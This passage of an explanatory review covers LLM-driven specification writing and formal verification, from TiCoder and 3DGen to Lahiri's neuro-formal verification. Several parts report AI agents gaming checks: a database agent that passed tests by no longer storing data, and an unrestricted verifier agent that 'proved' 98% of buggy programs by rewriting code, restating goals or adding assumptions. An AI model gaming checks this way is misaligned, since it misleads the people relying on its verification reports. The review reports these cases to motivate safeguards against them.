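The participants used a different assistant for each task. The first assistant only showed them five programs. The second had them judge whether two tests were right and removed the programs that their answers ruled out. The third showed them only the inputs of the two tests and had them give the outputs. The researchers varied the pairing of tasks and assistants so that an easy task would not favour one assistant.

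| | Five programs, no questions | User judges tests | User supplies outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental effort and stress (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), while the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced the reported burden.

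The study was small, since each participant used each assistant only once. Conditions also favoured TiCoder. The researchers selected the programs, taking the incorrect ones from GPT-3.5, and made sure each test would rule out one or two programs. Participants could not change the request or edit the code. The result is good evidence that a well-chosen test helps people judge code, but little evidence of how often TiCoder would find such a test in everyday work.

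Users can also give wrong answers. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone shown this as a finished test accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Given that answer, TiCoder discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the model had proposed 3, users might have accepted it.

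### Postconditions from plain English

Endres and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open model StarChat to write postconditions from the English descriptions of 164 Python tasks. They counted a postcondition as correct if the reference solution satisfied it on every test. To measure its strength, they had GPT-3.5 write faulty programs for the same tasks and counted how many the postcondition caught.

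When the researchers asked GPT-4 to describe the whole behaviour of a function, 63% of its postconditions were correct, and the correct ones caught 85% of the faulty programs on average. When they asked it to describe just one aspect, 77% were correct, but these caught only 52%. The most common kind of postcondition was also the weakest, checking only the type of the result, for instance that it was a whole number.

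The researchers then tested the 525 usable bugs in Defects4J. Postconditions from GPT-4 and StarChat caught 64 of them, or 12.2%. This is the "one in eight" that Lahiri cites in 2026, and it pools the results from both models and two ways of prompting them. The best single setup, GPT-4 with the faulty code in the prompt, caught 47 bugs, or 9%.

One of the 64 bugs was in a program that wraps text to a given width. The comment above the procedure gave the width as the number of characters to display per line, but some lines came out longer. GPT-4 used the comment to write an assertion that no line of the result exceeds the width, and this assertion fails on the faulty version.

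A postcondition counted as catching a bug only if it rejected the faulty code and accepted the corrected code. A programmer looking for an unknown bug has no corrected code to check postconditions against. Even in the best setup, only 39% of GPT-4's postconditions compiled and passed all the tests on the corrected code. The study shows that comments contain enough information to expose real bugs, but a programmer using these models would have had to sort through many wrong assertions.

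The method complemented TOGA. Between them, the two found 101 different bugs, and only five were found by both. Most of the bugs TOGA found involved unexpected or missing error signals, which the postconditions did not cover.

### Measuring a specification

If a model writes the specification, someone has to check that it is right. No program can check this completely, because the intent exists only in the user's mind. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) proposed a partial check that needs only tests, so it works before anyone has written the code.

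A sound specification accepts all correct behaviour, and a complete one rejects all incorrect behaviour. Lahiri approximates both with tests. A specification is sound for a set of tests if it accepts the right output of every test. For completeness, a tool changes each output to produce wrong ones, and the score is the share of these that the specification rejects:

completeness = altered outputs rejected ÷ all altered outputs

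A specification that is always true is perfectly sound but scores 0 for completeness.

Dafny specifications often contain "for every" or "there exists", which a computer cannot evaluate simply by running them. Lahiri's tool therefore replaces the body of the procedure with one that returns the chosen output for the chosen input, then uses Dafny's verifier to check whether the new body satisfies the specification.

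In one case, the task was to find the elements that two arrays have in common. GPT-4 had written a specification with two requirements:

- If x is in the result, then x is in both arrays.
- No element appears twice in the result.

The researchers who built the dataset had rated this specification as strong. One test uses the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], whose common elements are 4 and 5. The specification accepts the right answer, [4, 5], and rejects [6], because 6 is not in the second array. But it also accepts [4] and [5], which each omit a common element, and it would accept an empty list for any two arrays. The specification's completeness score was 0.6. Changing "if" in the first requirement to "if and only if" fixes the problem by requiring every common element to appear.

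Lahiri applied the tool to 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications, and the scores agreed with the human ratings in most cases. They also showed that people had rated three specifications too highly, including this one. In at least three other cases, the problem was a test that someone had copied incorrectly, such as one that gave the cube of 5 as 25. The check also confirmed that GPT-4 had misinterpreted "remove duplicates" when it wrote a Dafny specification for it.

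Of the remaining 89 specifications, many failed only because the prototype could not read the Dafny files properly, but some were hard for the verifier. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, it has to consider every smaller number that might divide it. The method also depends on good tests and realistic errors. Lahiri's tool made random changes, such as dropping an element from a list, and a specification that rejects those may still accept the mistakes that people and language models make.

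### 3DGen

3DGen used tests in a similar way on a security problem. Code that reads network messages must handle malicious input, and errors in it are a major source of vulnerabilities. Documents called RFCs define internet message formats in English and diagrams. Microsoft already had a language named 3D for describing such formats and a tool, EverParse, that turns a 3D description into C code. EverParse guarantees that the C code is memory-safe and accepts exactly the messages the description allows. But people had to write the descriptions, and one set of about 5,000 lines for Microsoft's networking software had taken 18 months.

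In *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from the RFCs. The 3D compiler checked that each attempt was valid 3D. 3DGen then ran the description on a set of test messages and returned any failures to GPT-4, which could revise its work up to 15 times. Some test messages came from real network traffic. The Z3 solver generated the others by finding messages that a draft description would accept or reject, and the network analyser Wireshark classified them as valid or invalid.

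With Wireshark as the judge, 3DGen succeeded on 9 of 20 formats. The researchers traced the other 11 failures to differences between Wireshark and the RFCs. In most of them Wireshark was more lenient. The standard for RTP, which carries audio and video, defines version 2 of the protocol, and GPT-4's descriptions required that number, but Wireshark accepted others. Two of the researchers read the RFCs and corrected the labels by hand, after which 3DGen produced at least one passing description for all 20 formats. The full score therefore depended on human judgment about what the standards meant. (Lahiri's 2026 article names DNS, TLS extensions and QUIC among the 20, but the original paper's list contains none of them.)

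A description can also pass all the tests and still be wrong. For ARP, a protocol that links network addresses to devices, one of three candidates wrongly allowed extra data at the end of a message. It passed because no test contained such a message. To find errors like this, 3DGen can use Z3 to find a message that one candidate accepts and another rejects, much as SymDiff compares two versions of a program. The same comparison revealed mistakes in three of seven descriptions by human experts.

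### Proofs and larger pieces of code

EverParse supplies the proof automatically, but most verification-aware languages need the programmer to add proof annotations, such as loop invariants. AutoVerus uses language models to write these annotations for Rust programs that already have specifications. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *AutoVerus* that the tool proved 137 of 150 small programs, compared with 67 when they asked GPT-4o directly. The Verus verifier checks every proof, and AutoVerus also rejects attempts that alter the code or the specification to make the proof easier.

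Verus was so new that GitHub had fewer than 500 verified files for a model to learn from, according to *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (2024). The project generated its own training examples and, by Lahiri's account, filtered them using the measures of soundness and completeness. Its model was 3.6 times as accurate as GPT-4o at generating proofs.

Two later systems generate specifications for larger units of code. *ClassInvGen* (2025) produces class invariants for C++, conditions that must hold for a data structure whenever other code uses it. One such invariant can make many separate postconditions unnecessary, but developers must still confirm that it is right. *VeriStruct* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to complete data structures in Rust, generating both specifications and proofs. It verified 128 of 129 functions and completed ten of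 eleven modules. Because VeriStruct generates the specifications itself, a successful proof does not show that they match what the programmer wanted.

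## The 2026 case for intent formalization and its first tests

By 2026 language models could write code, specifications and proofs. In March of that year, in *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri argued that specifications would decide whether AI makes software "more reliable or merely more abundant". The argument rests on five claims:

- AI agents write code faster than people can review it.
- Such code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests, whether or not it is correct.
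- Tools that check code need specifications, and most code has none.
- Language models can now help write them.
- Only the user can say whether a specification is right.

### Code without review

In 2021, AI tools suggested a line or a small block of code, and the programmer decided whether to accept it. Agents now write, test and correct whole features, and some users accept the result with little or no review, a practice that Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding" in 2025. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the new interest in verification partly to this shift, because people understand programs less well when agents write them and need some other assurance. This part of Lahiri's argument is plausible, but he gives no figures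 for how much AI-written code people still read.

The claim that such code can look right but be wrong is easier to illustrate. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The new version passed the tests, which evidently did not check whether the data was stored.

### Tests, proofs and other checks

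Lahiri writes that once people stop reviewing code, formal specifications become the "only" scalable way to check that the code matches what the user meant. He counts any specification a computer can check as formal, from a single test to a description complete enough to generate the program.

Lahiri expects developers to combine different kinds of specifications. For example, tests can expose a bad postcondition, and postconditions can help a tool find invariants. A team might begin with a few tests where a request is ambiguous, as TiCoder does, and use full proofs only where a failure would be serious.

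This broad definition makes the word "only" easier to defend, because it counts every ordinary test suite as a formal specification. Even so, having a language model read the code and look for mistakes also scales. Logic bugs are hard for automated tools to find because they break the implicit rules of how a program should work and rarely cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. But Category, which verified critical parts of the Monad blockchain, reports that the verification exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. That is a company's account of one project, and neither result shows which approach is better in general.

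Requirements can also stay in English, as in GitHub's Spec Kit, which organizes AI coding around them. Lahiri considers such requirements useful for tracing code back to its purpose, but objects that no tool can check them mechanically. A model can still compare them with the code, but its judgment can't be reproduced as reliably as the result of a test or proof. Reproducibility is an advantage of formal specifications, though a narrower one than being the only check that scales.

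### Cheaper proofs

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) had already argued that AI should prove its code correct instead of leaving people to review it. Language models make mistakes in proofs, but a small program called a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so the model can keep trying until it succeeds. Kleppmann expected this to change the economics of verification.

Anthropic and the company Theorem tested that expectation on existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. All of the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

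EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 fuzz tests, Claude proved that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

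The researchers automatically converted fuzz tests that people had already written into specifications. HAVOC and SymDiff had also started from something that already existed. But a fuzz test usually checks little. A decompression routine that always returned an empty file would meet most of these specifications, unless the test also contained an assertion about the contents. Claude proved more about the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, showing that it conforms to a published standard. In each case, an existing test or document limited what could be proved.

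This supports the claim that missing specifications are now a major obstacle. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, though it comes from Runtime Verification, a company that does verification work and so has an interest in the question. It discusses an Anthropic engineer who had a model formalize a software kit and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus write that such a run is effective at finding bugs but does not show whether the code is correct.

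Tolmach and Klaus add that someone must choose the right model and assumptions. A programmer who writes as kirancodes fuzzed a verified implementation of zlib and found a buffer overflow, an access beyond the memory reserved for some data. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs rely on when they run, and the proof did not cover it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but takes little confidence from hearing that someone has verified a system. He notes that people mean many different things by the phrase.

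### Small proof-oriented tests

Models can also write the specifications, but it is harder to tell whether these are right. ScienceToStartup summarizes an evaluation in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of problems, but only 81.3% under a stricter score based on logical equivalence. Outside a benchmark, there is usually no reference specification to compare with.

Lahiri and Nikhil Swamy, also of Microsoft Research, worked on this problem with a large body of AI-written specifications. Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes how agents, mostly supervised by one researcher, wrote more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs in a few weeks. The agents worked in F* and a related language, Pulse, and covered about 50 data structures and algorithms from a standard textbook.

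In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (April 2026), Swamy and Lahiri asked whether these specifications were precise enough to prove anything about a program that uses the algorithms. A small proof-oriented test calls the verified code on a tiny input, then proves what the result must be from the specification, not the code. For insertion sort, the input is [3, 1, 2]. The specification requires the result to be sorted and to contain exactly the input's items. Only [1, 2, 3] fits, so the proof succeeds. If the specification required only that the result be sorted, [5, 6, 7] would also fit, and the proof would fail.

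Lahiri's 2024 method checked a specification against a sample of wrong outputs, whereas a small proof-oriented test rules out every wrong output for its input. The proofs take more effort, so people wrote few of them, but agents can now write them.

Agents wrote such tests for all 52 algorithms and found gaps in the specifications of eight. One was for a hash table, which stores keys in an array so that a program can find them quickly. This table has a fixed size and can fill up, so its insert procedure returns true if it stored the key and false if it did not. The specification had two parts:

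- If insert returns true, the key is in the table and a search will find it.
- If insert returns false, the table is unchanged.

Both statements are reasonable, but neither limits when insert may return false, so a procedure that does nothing and always returns false meets the specification. The test created an empty table with three slots, inserted the key 0 and searched for it. Because the specification allowed the insertion to fail even in an empty table, the agent could not prove that the search would succeed. It had to add a branch for a failed insertion and described the weakness in a comment. With the corrected specification, the test no longer needs that branch and proves that the search finds the key.

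The code did store keys. The gap still matters because nobody could use the old specification to prove that a larger program's insertions work. An agent could also later replace the code with a version that always fails, and that version would still pass verification.

The most serious gap was in the specification of Prim's algorithm, which connects every point in a network using links with the lowest total weight. The specification fixed the sizes of the output arrays and a few boundary values, but did not require the links to connect the points. The test used a triangle whose links had weights 1, 2 and 3. The correct answer is the links with weights 1 and 2, but the agents could not prove this until they had strengthened the specification over several rounds.

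Swamy and Lahiri reviewed the tests and told the agents in plain English what was wrong with the specifications, so the repairs were not fully automatic. They caution that the other 44 specifications may have gaps that such small tests miss. An agent could also fit a specification to the tests, for example by describing only lists of three items, though they have not seen this happen. As a safeguard, they suggest having separate agents write the tests and hiding the tests from the agents that write the proofs.

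### Neuro-formal verification

Lahiri used a similar precaution in a method for ordinary programming languages. In August 2026, Lahiri presented neuro-formal verification, in which an AI agent translates ordinary code into a verification-aware language and an established verifier checks the proof. The full method has five stages:

1. The agent formalizes the program's preconditions and the behaviour of the library functions it calls, using their documentation. It also turns the developer's description of the desired property into an assertion.
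2. It translates the program.
3. It translates the assertion.
4. It searches for a proof, and the verifier checks each attempt.
5. It explains the proof in terms of the original program.

Lahiri's example is a Python function that adds 1 to every number in a list `l` and returns the average:

    return sum(x + 1 for x in l) / len(l)

The assertion is that the result equals the average of the original list plus 1. The function's docstring, a short description in the code, requires a non-empty list, and this becomes the precondition. From Python's documentation of `sum`, the agent writes a definition in Dafny: the sum of an empty list is 0, and the sum of any other list is its first item plus the sum of the rest. If the list has n items with the sum s, adding 1 to each item makes the sum s + n. The average is then

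(s + n) / n = s / n + 1

and Dafny checks the whole argument. (The example uses exact fractions, so there is no rounding.)

If the agent finds no proof, the program may still be correct, so the method requires a proof that the assertion fails before reporting a bug. Suppose the programmer mistakenly adds 1 to the total instead of to each item. The agent proposes the list [0, 0]. The function returns 1/2 for this list, but the assertion requires 1, and Dafny confirms the violation.

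The agent does not see the assertion while it writes the preconditions and library definitions and translates the program. An agent that saw the assertion could make it easier to prove, for instance by adding a precondition that excludes the failing inputs or by correcting the bug during translation. The method then freezes the preconditions, definitions and translation so the agent cannot change them during the proof search. Each translated line carries a label that quotes its Python source line or marks it as an addition.

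To see whether these restrictions matter, Lahiri also gave an agent the verifier without them. The agent "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. Dafny accepted all these proofs, but they often proved something other than the original claim. In 57% of the false proofs, the agent rewrote the code. In 35% it restated the goal using functions it had invented, and in the other 8% it relied on an explicit assumption.

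### Results on 206 Python programs

The experiment used 103 short programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program. The median program had seven lines. Lahiri supplied the assertions and left out the final explanation, so the trial covered only part of the method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the translation and the proof search. A second version used CBMC, a tool that searches C programs for failures within a limited number of passes through each loop. This version reported bugs but never declared a program correct.

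| Method | Verdicts | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro-formal verification with Dafny | 128 | 118 | 10 | 78 |
| Neuro-formal verification with CBMC | 72 | 65 | 7 | 134 |
| Language model as judge | 206 | 148 | 58 | 0 |
| Agent and verifier without stages | about 202 | about 101 | about 101 | about 4 |

The judge based its verdict directly on the program and the assertion. It missed only 2 of the 103 bugs but rejected 56 of the 103 correct programs. Its approvals were therefore reliable, since 47 of the 49 programs it accepted were correct, but more than a third of its rejections were mistaken. A judge like this is useful as a first screen if someone can re-examine what it rejects. Neuro-formal verification left many programs undecided, but 92% of its verdicts were right and each came with evidence that a person can inspect, so it is better suited to cases where a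 developer needs a reason for the verdict. The agent without stages did not help distinguish correct programs from buggy ones.

These rates depend on half of the programs being buggy. When the Dafny version searched only for bugs, it reported 47 of the buggy programs and wrongly reported 6 of the correct ones. If only one program in ten were buggy and the error rates stayed the same, about half of its bug reports and about five in six of the judge's rejections would be false. Lahiri suggests that such a tool would be invaluable with something like 99.99% accuracy, which is far above these results.

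The results also depend on a strong model. With GPT-5 mini, the method proved 56 correct programs but also 38 buggy ones. Conventional tools did even worse on this set. Nagini, an existing verifier for Python, proved only 2% of the programs, even after an agent added the type information it needs.

When run separately, the searches for proofs and for bugs produced 11 apparent errors, nine of them due to wrong preconditions. All six false bug reports involved inputs that make the Python program violate the assertion but that the docstring probably wasn't meant to cover. One docstring asks for 2^n modulo p, and the assertion requires a result of at least 0 and less than p. The agent chose p = −1, for which no such result exists. The other three wrong preconditions were too strict and excluded the inputs that exposed the bug. For two of these programs, the agent had translated a list of numbers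 as a list of whole numbers, although the bug appeared only with fractions. Deciding which inputs to expect had also been a problem in angelic verification.

One of the remaining errors occurred even with the assertion hidden. A buggy function returned one more than the largest item in a list. The agent copied this function's loop into its definition of Python's `max`, so the definition contained the same bug and the proof succeeded. The last apparent error was a mistake in the benchmark. The program failed only on negative numbers, which its docstring excludes, so the proof was right.

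Many of the assertions are weak. They come from the postconditions that GPT-4 wrote for the 2023 study, and for each task Lahiri took the one that caught the most faulty programs. He removed 13 that checked only the type of the result, but at least 16 of the remaining 103 check only its length. For one sorting task, the assertion requires only that the output be as long as the input, so a function that returns the list unsorted passes. For the function that decides whether a number is prime, the assertion requires only that it not classify numbers below 2 as prime, so a proof shows nothing about its answers for 2 and above. Lahiri also picked buggy programs that the assertions were known to catch. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can tell if code meets a given assertion, which is much easier than telling whether the code does what the user wanted.
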